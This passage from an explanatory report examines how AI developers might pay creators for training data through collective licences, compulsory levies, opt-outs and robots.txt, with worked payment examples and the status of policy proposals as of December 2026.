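4. Blanket licence. For that one fee, the station or bar may play anything in the repertoire as often as it likes.
5. Usage data. Stations report what they play. For bars, societies often use samples, or assume that bars play roughly what the radio plays.
6. Distribution. The society subtracts its costs and divides the rest according to use.

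A song's payment is (*F* − *C*) × *u* / *U*, where *F* is the total fees collected, *C* is the society's costs, *u* is the number of times the song was played and *U* is the number of plays for all songs. If a society collects £10 million, spends £1 million and counts 90 million plays, each play earns 10p. A song with 5,000 plays earns £500, which its writer and publisher share. Other societies use different measures. ALCS (2024), the British writers' society, calculates payments for television scripts by multiplying each writer's percentage share by a rate for the minutes broadcast.

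Training has no equivalent of a play, because a developer runs its whole collection through the model, usually once or a few times. A society must therefore divide the money by some other rule, and its choice can greatly change each creator's share. Suppose it has £9,000 to share among a novel of 100,000 words that sold 40,000 copies, a textbook of 250,000 words that sold 4,500, and a poetry collection of 10,000 words that sold 500.

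| Rule | Novel | Textbook | Poetry collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | £3,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| By number of words | £2,500 | £6,250 | £250 |
| By copies sold | £8,000 | £900 | £100 |

None of these rules measures what the model gained from each book, so the split is crude, but a licence is still possible. Societies that license photocopying have relied on surveys and guesswork for decades, and their members mostly tolerate this.

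A bigger difference is that playing music in a bar without a licence is plainly illegal, which is why bars buy them. That took time to establish. ASCAP began in 1914, and restaurants resisted paying, arguing that they charged for food, not music. The US Supreme Court ruled against them in 1917. Societies selling AI training licences are still waiting for a similar ruling, and most judges who have considered training so far have leaned towards finding that it doesn't need a licence.

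### Licences that cover people who never joined

An ordinary collective licence is voluntary and covers only the works of creators who have authorised a collecting society to license them. In the early 1960s the Nordic countries introduced extended collective licences, mainly for broadcasters that could not trace every author whose work they wanted to use. A society that represents a large share of the authors in a field signs an agreement with a user, and the law applies that agreement to similar works by non-members. Non-members can claim payment on the same terms as members and can withdraw their works.

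Norway's National Library uses a collective licence to put books online for readers in Norway. It pays the society Kopinor by the page, and the licence covers books by authors who never joined Kopinor.

An extended licence covers many more people than a voluntary one, but it also leaves money uncollected. In a country with 100,000 writers, of whom 30,000 join the society and 2,000 object to the licence, a voluntary licence would cover 30,000 and an extended one 98,000. If the fund were €9.8 million, each of the 98,000 would be due €100. But if the society couldn't find 60,000 of them, €6 million would have no recipient. EU law allows a society to treat such money as non-distributable after about three years. Its members then decide what to do with the money, so they may benefit if the society doesn't search very hard for the missing writers.

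Denmark and Sweden have general rules that let societies agree extended licences in fields the law doesn't list, so in principle a society there could try one for AI training without new legislation. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows every member state to adopt similar rules, for well-defined uses where asking each author would be impractical. No commercial chatbot developer seems to have signed an extended licence for training, in the Nordic countries or elsewhere. One obstacle is that these licences apply only to uses within the country, so a Danish licence would do little for a developer that trains in Texas.

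Creators have also resisted. Spain's culture ministry proposed extended licences for AI training in November 2024 and withdrew the plan two months later, after creators' groups objected to having their work licensed by default. Their objection was reasonable, because a right to withdraw only helps people who know about the licence. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a French scheme for out-of-print books on similar grounds, because the scheme did not ensure that each author heard about it in time to object.

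### The British, American and Swedish licences

Three British societies are developing a licence for generative AI. Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) represents publishers, ALCS represents writers, and the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells licences on behalf of both. CLA first promised the licence for the third quarter of 2025, but PLS did not start asking publishers to opt in until March 2026.

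Any publisher of books, magazines, journals or digital news can take part, whether or not it belongs to PLS (Tobitt, 2026, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*). CLA has built an online store from which AI companies would get the files. Wiggin's *AI and Publishing* explains that publishers choose which works to offer and for which uses: training, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task) or retrieval. The licence covers only text, CLA's Serena Dederding told the UK Parliament. CLA would deduct its running costs from the fees and distribute the rest, according to the National Law Review. The societies don't seem to have published a price or a formula for dividing the money.

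More than 250 publishers have opted in, according to Books+Publishing's *More than 250 UK publishers opt in to collective AI licensing scheme*. That is at most 6% of the more than 4,500 publishers PLS represents. No AI developer appears to have signed. CLA was in early discussions with AI companies in March, and in September PLS's *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) still called collective licensing "a possible route" for publishers and named no buyer.

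The same societies already earn money from workplace use of AI. Since May 2025, CLA's licences for businesses and public bodies have let staff copy articles and book extracts into the prompts they give AI tools. These permissions don't cover training. ALPSP's *PLS consultation on workplace generative AI permissions* says that publishers received the first payments in March 2026. The price of the business licence depends on a firm's industry and its number of professional employees, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*. So the money comes from law firms and drug companies that were buying a copying licence anyway, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Google don't have to contribute.

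The US Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) followed a similar path. It opened in 1978, when the current Copyright Act took effect, according to a talk by its chief executive (Armstrong, 2025). Publishers and authors decide whether to take part, and businesses pay an annual fee that depends largely on their size and industry. CCC divides the money partly by surveying what employees copy. In July 2024 it extended these annual licences to AI tools that employees use inside a company. The following year it announced a separate licence for training systems that the public would use, but no large AI developer seems to have taken it.

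CCC's history shows why a society might offer a licence before anyone wants it. In 1994 a US appeals court ruled that Texaco had infringed copyright when its scientists photocopied journal articles for their files. The court reasoned in part that Texaco could have bought a licence from CCC, so the copying cost publishers income. Faulder calls collective licensing "the best defence to exceptions to copyright". That defence may be weaker for AI training, since Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm.

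STIM, the Swedish society that represents songwriters, composers and music publishers, launched a licence in September 2025 for developers who want to train AI on its members' songs. Developers pay licence fees and a share of their revenue, so songwriters earn something even if the product fails. Developers must also use outside software designed to trace each output to the songs it draws on, to help divide the money. The first licensee was Songfox, a small Stockholm start-up. STIM controls rights in compositions but not recordings, so a developer that trains on audio still needs permission from record labels.

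### The Internet Licensing Collective

In the United States, a non-profit, the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), announced on 12 November 2026 that Yahoo would pay for content in its AI search engine, Scout. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the ILC represents more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms.

The RSL Collective started in September 2025 alongside a file format for stating licence terms. Joining was free, and the founders modelled it on ASCAP and BMI, according to RSL Collective's *Collective Representation for the Internet*. Members can still make their own deals. Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content* counted just over 50 partners some time after the launch. The growth since then is probably smaller than it looks, because a single company such as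 People Inc. owns dozens of brands.

Yahoo pays one blanket fee for everything in the collective. Co-founder Doug Leeds would not say how much, but he said the fee depends on "demand-side revenue" (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). That presumably means what Scout earns from users and advertisers. Leeds added that "as the revenue scales, the percentage scales". If he meant that literally, a start-up might pay, for example, 5% of its revenue while a giant pays 20%. The aim is to charge new companies little and collect more from the ones that succeed.

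The collective then divides the fee according to how Scout used each publisher's content. A publisher's share depends on whether Scout only consulted an article or displayed material from it, and on whether it credited the publisher. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes an example in which an answer that uses an article to check a fact might earn the publisher less than one that shows detailed election results and credits the Associated Press.

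Suppose the pool for one month is $100,000, and checking a fact counts as one point while a credited display counts as four. (These weights are invented.) If Scout checks 200,000 facts and makes 50,000 credited displays, the total is 400,000 points. Each point is worth 25 cents, so a credited display earns $1. If Scout uses twice as much content the next month but Yahoo's revenue stays flat, the pool is still $100,000 and a credited display earns 50 cents.

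Unlike a fixed price per request, this arrangement gives Yahoo no reason to ration articles or to prefer cheap kinds of use, because its bill doesn't change with use. The publishers bear the risk of heavy use and compete with each other for shares of a fixed pool. Yahoo's software selects whose work appears in an answer, so in practice it also determines which publishers get paid.

The extra money for credited use can be justified even though a credit already gives the publisher some publicity, because publicity isn't worth much if nobody clicks. The Reuters Institute found that only a third of users say they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, while 28% rarely or never do. A credit is also decent evidence that the article mattered to the answer. The harder case is a reporter who spends six months uncovering something that Scout then uses only to check another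 site's summary. She did the expensive work, but her employer gets only the small payment. Copyright doesn't protect facts, though, so even a small payment for checking one is more than a publisher could demand in court.

Guaglione reports an estimate from the consultancy Mather Economics that collective licensing could pay publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate comes from an economic model that uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and assumptions about how training data improves AI systems. No AI company has agreed to anything like it. For comparison, PLS puts all known AI data licensing since 2023 at $3.2 billion. WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026) reports that a speaker from the collective said at an industry event in spring 2026 that publishers' compensation was then "effectively zero".

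Yahoo is also an unusually friendly first customer. It runs large news and finance sites, and the RSL Collective listed it as a supporter at the start, alongside Reddit, Ziff Davis and Medium. The deal shows that the mechanism can attract a paying customer, but it is much weaker evidence that a company with no publishing business would sign.

### Half of GPT-NL's revenue

GPT-NL is a Dutch language model that the research organisation TNO is developing with two public partners. Its developers use news archives only with permission, under an agreement with NDP Nieuwsmedia, the Dutch news publishers' association. The publishers get nothing upfront but receive 50% of the revenue from licensing the model, divided according to usage.

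Half of GPT-NL's licence fees is a large share, but it could be worth far less to publishers than the just under 5% of revenue that many would be delighted to get from a large AI company. If GPT-NL earns €2 million in licence fees, the pool is €1 million, and 20 equal publishers would get €50,000 each. A 1% share of a developer's €10 billion revenue would be €100 million. Wolters Kluwer's two-part blog post *GPT-NL respects copyright* argues that the benchmarks so far suggest the model can't compete, in which case the publishers' half would be worth very little.

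The post favours a levy, which the law would require developers to pay whether or not they signed a licence. GPT-NL alone can't prove that respecting copyright produces a weak model, though the post treats it as proof. The project began with about €13.5 million in public money, a tiny budget compared with those of the leading developers, and it might have lagged even with unlimited training data. Some customers, such as courts and ministries, may also accept a weaker model if they know where its training data came from.

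Still, the criticism of the payment terms seems right. Publishers handed over their archives and took on all the risk that the model would fail to sell. A guaranteed minimum would have shared that risk, although a small public project might not have been able to afford one. Individual journalists have even less certainty. The Dutch authors' union, the Auteursbond, says it is unclear whether or how the people who wrote the archived articles will be paid.

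### Who gave permission?

A society can only license rights that its members hold. A publisher's right to opt in to an AI licence depends on its contracts with authors, which may be decades old. A similar dispute arose in 2001, when Random House tried to stop a start-up from selling e-books of novels by Kurt Vonnegut and others. A federal judge found that contracts for publication "in book form" probably didn't include e-books. The Authors Guild similarly argues that a standard trade contract leaves AI training rights with the author. If so, a developer could buy a licence from a society and still face a claim from the author.

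The same doubt applies to Reddit and Medium, which both backed the collective that became the ILC. What their users agreed to when they signed up determines whether the companies can sell permission to use the posts or only access to them.

### Why would an AI company buy one?

In Tobitt's report, Tom West, the chief executive of PLS, gives three reasons: good content is getting harder to obtain because websites are blocking crawlers, a licence gives legal certainty, and AI companies are realising that they need people to keep producing new work.

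The access argument is the best of the three. A specialist publisher's back catalogue may be behind a paywall or in files never put online, and a society can gather hundreds of such catalogues in one place. Digiday reports that Google is willing to pay for this kind of controlled access, including archives and data feeds, but resists paying for training itself. Gaps in the repertoire also don't matter much for retrieval, because a search tool can work with only the 3,000 brands in a collective.

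Legal certainty is much harder to deliver for training. Suppose a licence covers 5% of the works in a developer's collection. The developer still needs fair use, or the EU's exception for text and data mining, to cover the other 95%. If that defence succeeds, it probably covers the licensed 5% too, and the developer has paid for permission it didn't need. If the defence fails, the developer still faces serious liability for the unlicensed works. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about voluntary licences, and notes that small creators, whom AI threatens most, are the least likely to hear about a scheme or have time to join it. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) goes further and argues that no licensing market, however well it works, can cover most of what models learn from.

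The rightsholders most likely to sue tend to be big publishers and record labels, which can negotiate for themselves, so the threat of lawsuits may not make the 5% worth buying. Wolters Kluwer cites a British Film Institute report that counted more than 79 direct deals worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025. Once a developer has licences from the largest rightsholders, it can do without a society that represents the rest. Class actions weaken this objection somewhat, because *Bartz* combined hundreds of thousands of books into a single very expensive claim. But that claim was about piracy, and a developer can avoid a similar one by buying its books.

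As for West's third reason, AI companies may well need people to keep writing, but each would prefer that its competitors pay for it, because one company's licence fee supports journalism that all of them can use.

National law doesn't force AI companies to get a licence either. Britain's exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model there generally needs permission, but it can train in another country instead. Getty dropped its main training claim against Stability AI in 2025 because it had too little evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

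A collecting society can sue developers who won't buy a licence, as the German music society GEMA has done. GEMA published terms for an AI licence in September 2024, asking for 30% of a provider's net income. It sued OpenAI that November and Suno the following January, and won both cases in Munich. If the rulings stand, companies that want to offer a music generator in Germany will have a much stronger reason to seek a licence from GEMA.

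## How would a compulsory levy on AI companies work?

A compulsory levy would let AI companies train on published works without permission but require them to pay a set charge for the benefit of creators. Creators would have a right to be paid but could not refuse the use of their work. Making payment compulsory would solve the main problem with voluntary collective licences, which is that AI developers rarely buy them. No country seems to have passed such a law for AI training, but several detailed designs exist.

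A statutory licence is similar to a levy. The law grants permission, and a public body sets the price if the two sides can't agree. Australian schools copy textbook pages under a licence of this kind. They pay a collecting society called the Copyright Agency, and a tribunal settles disputes over the rate. A levy and a statutory licence would affect an AI developer in much the same way, because under either one it would pay by formula and no rights holder could refuse permission.

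### The precedent of the tape recorder

Germans started taping music at home in the 1950s. A court ruled in 1955 that this could infringe copyright, but the music society GEMA could not find out who was doing it. GEMA wanted shops to check the identity of everyone who bought a tape recorder, but in 1964 Germany's top civil court rejected the idea, partly to protect people's privacy at home. The following year parliament made home taping legal and put a charge on the recorders instead.

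Most EU countries have a private-copying levy like this. Under a 2001 directive, a country that permits private copying must ensure that rightsholders receive "fair compensation". Manufacturers and importers pay a small sum on each phone or memory card, and collecting societies divide the money. In France the charge on a new smartphone has been as high as €14, and a quarter of the proceeds goes to festivals, training and other cultural projects.

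This precedent is useful because nobody has to prove any copying. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a country may presume that people use such devices to copy. An AI levy would likewise presume that a model has learned from published work, so a novelist wouldn't need to show that her book was in a secret dataset. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025) argues that if everyone pays by formula, it matters much less that developers hide their training data.

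The comparison with private-copying levies is weaker on the amount owed. The same court said that compensation for private copying should reflect the harm to creators. Most AI proposals instead take a share of the developer's revenue, which may not match that harm. A coding assistant that earns billions could owe a large sum without reducing any poet's sales, while a free music generator could owe nothing even if it put composers out of work.

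### Training, selling access or producing output?

The obvious trigger for a levy is training, since that is when the copying happens. India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade took this approach in a working paper of December 2025. According to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, developers would have the right to train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, and rightsholders could not opt out. Developers would owe the owners royalties, payable only once they made money from the model.

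If a levy is triggered by training, a developer can avoid it by training its model in a country that has no levy. Charging for the sale of the model instead prevents this. Open Future, a European think tank, published a proposal on 10 November 2026 that would charge any company supplying commercial access to a model in the EU, wherever it trained that model. The charge would also cover older models, so one trained in 2023 would start generating payments as soon as the law took effect.

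Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, had already called for a similar levy in the Financial Times. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that all companies marketing or operating AI models commercially in Europe, including American and Chinese firms, would pay a share of their revenue. In exchange, they would be protected from liability for training on material accessible online. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) sets out a British version, in which compulsory payment is a condition of access to the UK market.

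The last option is to charge for what the model produces. Martin Senftleben, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, proposed this in a 2023 article, *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*. AI providers would pay a lump sum for generating literary and artistic content that can replace human work, even if it doesn't resemble any particular work. Collecting societies would receive the money and could put it into funds that support human authors and artists. The rationale is that AI replaces paid human work, for example when a client types a prompt instead of commissioning an illustrator. The Berlin law professor Katharina de la Durantaye also thinks legislators should intervene where AI threatens to replace human work, so that rightsholders share in the value AI creates.

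Germany's government has adopted a version of this idea. Stefanie Hubig, the justice minister, outlined it in a speech on 9 November 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*). Providers would pay when their systems generate content in the EU, even if the result contains no recognisable existing work. Hubig argues that EU law governs content generated in the EU, so it does not matter where the system was trained.

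Deciding which outputs the levy should cover is difficult. A jingle for a radio advert replaces a composer's work fairly directly, a meeting summary replaces no creative work, and a bedtime story might replace a picture book or nothing. The German plan applies to output that competes directly with human work, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*, notes that it doesn't define direct competition or specify who would decide. No provider could judge this prompt by prompt. A workable levy would probably vary by product, charging music generators on all their revenue and chatbots only on the share of use classified as creative in surveys. If a chatbot earned €1 billion and that share was 30%, its provider would pay the levy on €300 million.

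### Charging revenue, compute or users

Revenue is the most popular base for a levy. Companies already report it, and a start-up with no sales would owe nothing. But companies often bundle AI with other products. Suppose a search company earns €20 billion a year from advertising in Europe, and a quarter of its results pages carry an AI answer. A 2% levy might raise nothing, because the company sells no access to the model. It might raise €400 million if the law counted all the advertising revenue, or €100 million if it counted a quarter. Open Future lists the treatment of "deemed model access" among its unsettled questions, and the term presumably refers to cases like this one.

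Whether the levy applies to European or worldwide revenue matters even more. Under the proposal in India's working paper, developers would pay a share of their global gross revenue, according to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). If a developer earns €50 billion worldwide and €10 billion of it in Europe, a levy of 5% on global revenue comes to €2.5 billion, or a quarter of its European revenue. If ten countries each charged 5% of global revenue, the developer would owe half of that revenue, whereas if each charged 5% of the revenue earned within its borders, the total would be no more than 5% of global revenue.

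A levy on compute, the amount of calculation used in training, would apply even to companies that give their models away. But it would be a strange measure of what creators are owed, because a developer that found a way to train on the same books with half the calculation would pay half as much.

Charging per user is closer to the levy on phones. If Europe had 200 million users, a charge of €1 each would raise €200 million, the same as a 2% levy on €10 billion in revenue. The provider of a free chatbot with 50 million users would owe €50 million, instead of nothing under a revenue levy. That seems fairer to creators, who lose work to free tools as well as paid ones, but it would push providers to limit free access.

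### Who is exempt, and who gets the money?

Open Future would exempt research. It would also exempt developing and releasing an open-source model until someone supplies that model commercially. The system would exclude retrieval and paywalled articles, so publishers could still license those articles. In return for the levy, rightsholders would give up their current opt-out under Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive, but only for training on publicly available content.

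The proceeds would go into a single EU fund. Collecting societies would distribute the larger part to creators and rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers, who could not sign away their claims. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. An earlier version of the proposal, in *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025), would also have funded publicly owned AI systems.

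Libraries usually own no rights in their books, but there is a case for paying them out of a copyright levy because somebody had to digitise those books. Volunteers also wrote and checked Wikipedia without expecting royalties, and developers benefited from both kinds of work. Money that goes to an archive doesn't go to living writers, though, so creators' groups will probably fight over the size of that share.

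Mensch's fund would put money into new content and Europe's cultural sector. ITPro points out that this wouldn't pay individual creators for their existing work. A novelist might win a grant for her next book but receive nothing for the five already in the training data. The fund is therefore more cultural policy than compensation, although it would be far cheaper to run than a scheme that pays creators individually.

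| Proposal | What triggers payment | Base | Can rightsholders refuse training? | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian working paper | Training, once the model earns money | Global revenue | No | Copyright owners |
| Mistral | Offering models in Europe | Revenue | Not for material accessible online | A fund for new content and culture |
| Open Future | Selling model access in the EU | EU revenue from that access | Only by keeping works behind access controls | Creators, rightsholders, libraries and similar bodies |
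| Senftleben | Output that can replace human work | A lump sum | Not part of the scheme | Collecting societies, including their funds for artists |
| German government | Output that competes with human work | Undecided | Yes, and then negotiate individually | Rightsholders who allow training |

### What would each creator receive?

Few of the proposals specify a rate. The best-known figure comes from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, who suggested in a July 2025 draft report that generative AI companies pay 5% to 7% of their global revenue as an interim measure. Open Future objected that Voss had not said whose revenue, or from what activity. In India, a government-appointed committee would set the rate, and TaxTMI notes that courts could review it. For comparison, GEMA asks for 30% of a provider's net income under its voluntary licence, which covers only music.

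The average payment depends on five quantities:

average payment = *r* × *B* × (1 − *s*) / *n*

The average payment to each claimant depends on the levy rate, the revenue it applies to, the share set aside for libraries and similar bodies, the number of claimants, and the cost of running the scheme. A 2% levy on €10 billion raises €200 million. If a fifth goes to libraries and similar bodies, €160 million is left, and two million claimants get €80 each on average. Running costs, which this example leaves out, would reduce that amount.

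| Rate | Left after the fifth | 500,000 claimants | 2 million claimants | 10 million claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €80 million | €160 | €40 | €8 |
| 2% | €160 million | €320 | €80 | €16 |
| 5% | €400 million | €800 | €200 | €40 |
| 7% | €560 million | €1,120 | €280 | €56 |

The number of claimants affects each payment as much as the levy rate does. Raising the levy from 1% to 5% makes each payment five times larger, but admitting five times as many claimants cancels the increase. There could plausibly be ten million claimants if bloggers, amateur photographers and people who post on forums are eligible. If each received €8, checking their identity and bank details could easily cost as much as the payment.

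These figures are also averages. If shares followed sales or readership, a few thousand successful authors and large publishers would receive much of the money, and the typical claimant would get well under €80.

Creators could not live on €80 a year. It is about 2.5% of what the Anthropic settlement pays per book, without converting currencies, but a levy would pay every year and would include people who never registered a copyright in the United States. Payments would also grow with the industry. If European revenue rose to €100 billion and the number of claimants stayed the same, the average would be €800.

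### Why many rightsholders object

The first objection is that a levy overrides consent. Some writers and illustrators don't want to help build AI systems at any price, and a levy would let companies train on their work anyway and pay them €80. Its defenders can reply that most creators have very little power to refuse now, since American judges have mostly leaned towards allowing training, and an EU opt-out doesn't cover copies that somebody else has posted. That is a good practical answer, but it won't satisfy an illustrator who thinks the law should give her more control over her work, because a levy would reduce it.

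Publishers that can negotiate also have a commercial reason to object. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025), from the American news publishers' trade group, describes statutory licences as "generally disfavored". If a developer can get every book in Europe by paying 2%, it has no reason to offer $5,000 for three years' training rights to one of them. Mensch says licensing should continue to grow for uses beyond training, and Open Future would leave retrieval and paywalled content to the market. Most recent news deals concern retrieval, so news publishers would probably lose less than book publishers.

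If a legislature sets the levy rate, creators depend on it to keep the rate up to date. In 1909 the US Congress let record companies make recordings of songs that had already been recorded, for two cents a copy. The rate stayed at two cents until 1978, while consumer prices rose more than sixfold. AI companies can afford better lobbyists than songwriters can. Charging a percentage of revenue avoids the inflation problem, and regular review by a tribunal would help with the other problems, but the first rate would still come out of a political fight, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate the right one.

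### Why many developers object

Developers' basic complaint is that a levy charges them for something that is already legal. In *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper*, Akshat Agrawal (2026) argues on these lines that the Indian plan provides a remedy without first showing that anyone has committed a wrong.

That criticism gained force on 24 July 2026, when Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI. He held, provisionally and on the facts of that case, that training ChatGPT on ANI's articles did not infringe. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Bansal said it would be "economically unviable" to develop a language model if training needed licences from multiple sources. A levy would instead require one payment to one collector, so Bansal's reasoning counts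 against individual licensing but leaves the policy case for a levy largely unchanged.

A legislature can require payment without first finding that anyone did wrong. Home taping is lawful in Germany, yet people who buy phones there pay a levy for it. BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training* reports that the Indian committee was concerned a free exception would leave smaller creators in particular with little control or compensation.

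Developers also worry about paying twice, once to a publisher under a contract and again to the fund. Open Future partly addresses this by limiting the levy to models trained on publicly available content. A model built entirely on licensed or purchased data would owe nothing, but very few models are built that way. A fairer rule might let developers deduct what they pay for training licences, although this would give them an incentive to label other payments as training licences.

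Users would probably fund much of the levy, even though AI companies would pay it. A study for the European Parliament (2025) concludes that end users largely bear the cost of royalties. A 2% levy would add at most 40 cents to a €20 monthly subscription. The same study compared several regimes in an economic model and found that a statutory licence left society best off under most assumptions, because it gave developers wide access to works while maintaining the incentive to make new ones. This is the best economic evidence for a levy, but it depends on a regulator being able to set a sensible rate, which the songwriters' two-cent rate gives reason to doubt.

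Some developers want a levy. Mistral and the image-model company Black Forest Labs both advised Open Future on its mechanism. Mensch argues that Europe's patchy opt-out rules hold back European developers while foreign rivals ignore the rules. A levy would give Mistral legal certainty, and companies with much larger European sales would pay most of it.

### Would a levy break copyright treaties?

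Nearly every country belongs to the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. It lets a country permit copying without the author's consent in certain special cases, as long as the copying doesn't conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Lawyers call these conditions the three-step test.

Payment helps a levy meet the last step of the test, which limits harm to authors. The delegates who adopted the test in 1967 discussed companies that make large numbers of photocopies, and thought fair payment could keep the harm within reasonable limits. But payment doesn't help with the middle step, which protects the "normal exploitation" of a work. If selling training rights is now a normal way to earn money from a book, a law that lets every developer train for a fixed fee replaces that market. Rightsholders can point to existing deals,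 while supporters of a levy can answer that a blogger, who will never get such a deal, has no normal exploitation to lose. The test doesn't give an exact answer, but a levy that excludes paywalled works is easier to defend than India's, which covers everything that developers access lawfully.

The treaty also requires each country to treat foreign authors at least as well as its own. A European fund that pays copyright royalties would therefore owe money to American, Nigerian and Korean authors. Many claimants could be foreign, because much training data is in English. If eight million foreign claimants joined two million Europeans, the average payment in the 2% example would fall from €80 to €16.

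A levy that pays individual creators has to share the money with creators worldwide. Designing the levy as a tax that funds cultural grants would leave more freedom to spend the money in Europe, but such a tax may be impossible to pass. EU tax measures generally need the agreement of all 27 governments, and the United States has already threatened tariffs over European digital taxes.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

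The European Commission has been consulting on copyright reform, which it says is meant to improve creators' pay and give AI companies easier access to protected works. Open Future's mechanism and Germany's output plan are both responses to that consultation. The news agency report *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026) revealed the German plan on 27 November, before the government published the paper.

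Pressure from national governments grew quickly in November. On 17 November, eleven EU countries were calling for new copyright rules, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). Three days later, fifteen countries, including France, Poland and Spain, wanted a legislative proposal that would ensure fair payment, as Hesse (2026) reported in *KI und Urheberrecht*. On 3 December, thirteen countries went further into specifics and asked the Commission to consider a statutory right to payment for creators whose works go into developing AI, Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026) reported. Germany led this call too, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026).

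None of this obliges an AI company to pay yet. Mills expects draft legislation in the first half of 2027, and the member states and the European Parliament would then have to agree on a text. The Parliament may be harder to persuade than the member states. In March 2026 it called for fair payment, including for past use, but it rejected a global licence that would let companies train in return for a flat-rate payment, and it wanted rightsholders to remain able to exclude their works. Those positions are compatible with voluntary collective licensing, and perhaps with the German plan, which has an opt-out, but they are hard to reconcile with Open Future's mechanism, which depends on removing the opt-out.

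India's plan has stalled. The committee promised a second working paper by February 2026, but in October Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that it had yet to prepare one. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* describes retrospective royalties as part of the proposal, which would therefore also cover models that companies had already trained. Developers have a lot to lose if the plan is revived, and the Delhi ruling has given them a better argument against reviving it.

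In August 2025, Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, raised the possibility of a free copyright exception for text and data mining. Creators protested, and that October the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out. She asked an advisory group to consider whether the Copyright Act should provide for a paid collective licence or leave licensing voluntary. A compulsory scheme remains contested, and Australian creators have more reason to be wary of one than American creators do. Australia has no general fair use defence, so a developer that trains there without permission is probably already infringing copyright. Under a compulsory scheme, creators would give up a right to refuse that Australian courts might well enforce, though only against companies that train in Australia.

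## Do opt-outs and registries lead to payment?

Opt-outs and registries sometimes lead to payment, but mainly for publishers that AI companies already want to deal with. Opting out does not itself bring payment. The hope is that a developer who wants the work will then have to ask for permission, and the rightsholder can name a price. According to The Global Legal Post's *EUIPO outlines details of European ‘copyright home’ in report on Gen AI*, a study for the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) found that Article 4, the EU's exception for text and data mining, could create a market in licences for commercial data mining, provided that rightsholders opt out.

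Being able to refuse the use of their work isn't enough to get creators paid. As Schrepel argues against Szpunar, bargaining strength depends on what each side can do without a deal, and a chatbot that loses access to one publisher's work can use another's.

An opt-out only takes something away from a developer if four conditions hold:

1. The developer's software finds it.
2. The developer obeys it.
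3. It covers every copy of the work online.
4. The rightsholder made it before the developer collected the work for training.

The third condition is hard to meet when a work has many copies online. Suppose there are ten copies of a photograph, and for each one there is an 80% chance that a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) finds an opt-out and obeys it. If those chances are independent, the probability that the crawler skips all ten copies is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the developer has about an 89% chance of getting the photograph.

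### Asking crawlers to stay away

Most opt-outs rely on robots.txt, a text file that website owners have used since the 1990s to give crawlers instructions. The owner names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should avoid. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the big AI companies now publish separate crawler names for separate jobs. OpenAI collects training data with GPTBot and finds pages for its search results with OAI-SearchBot, so a newspaper can refuse the first and allow the second.

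A robots.txt file is a request that crawlers can ignore. Under the technical standard, its rules "are not a form of access authorization". A site owner also has to know the name of each crawler they want to block, or else block all of them and disappear from search engines. An illustrator who posts on a social network can't edit that network's file.

Developers can also get pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the web since 2008 and whose archive is the source of many training datasets. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the largest sources in one of these datasets, C4. By April 2024, sites holding 25.9% of the text had asked OpenAI's crawlers to stay out, but sites holding only 13.3% had asked the same of Common Crawl's. So about half of the text that OpenAI's crawlers were asked to leave alone was still available to Common Crawl.

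Many owners refuse in their terms of service instead. Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restricted 45% of the text in C4, compared with about 5% under a full robots.txt ban. In the EU these refusals may not count, because an online opt-out has to be machine-readable. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* describes an Amsterdam ruling of October 2024 that required metadata, tags or other technical means. A month earlier, a Hamburg court had suggested that ordinary prose might be enough. Hamburg's view seems more sensible because AI companies' own products can process prose, but a publisher would be unwise to rely on it.

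### Stating a price, or a preference

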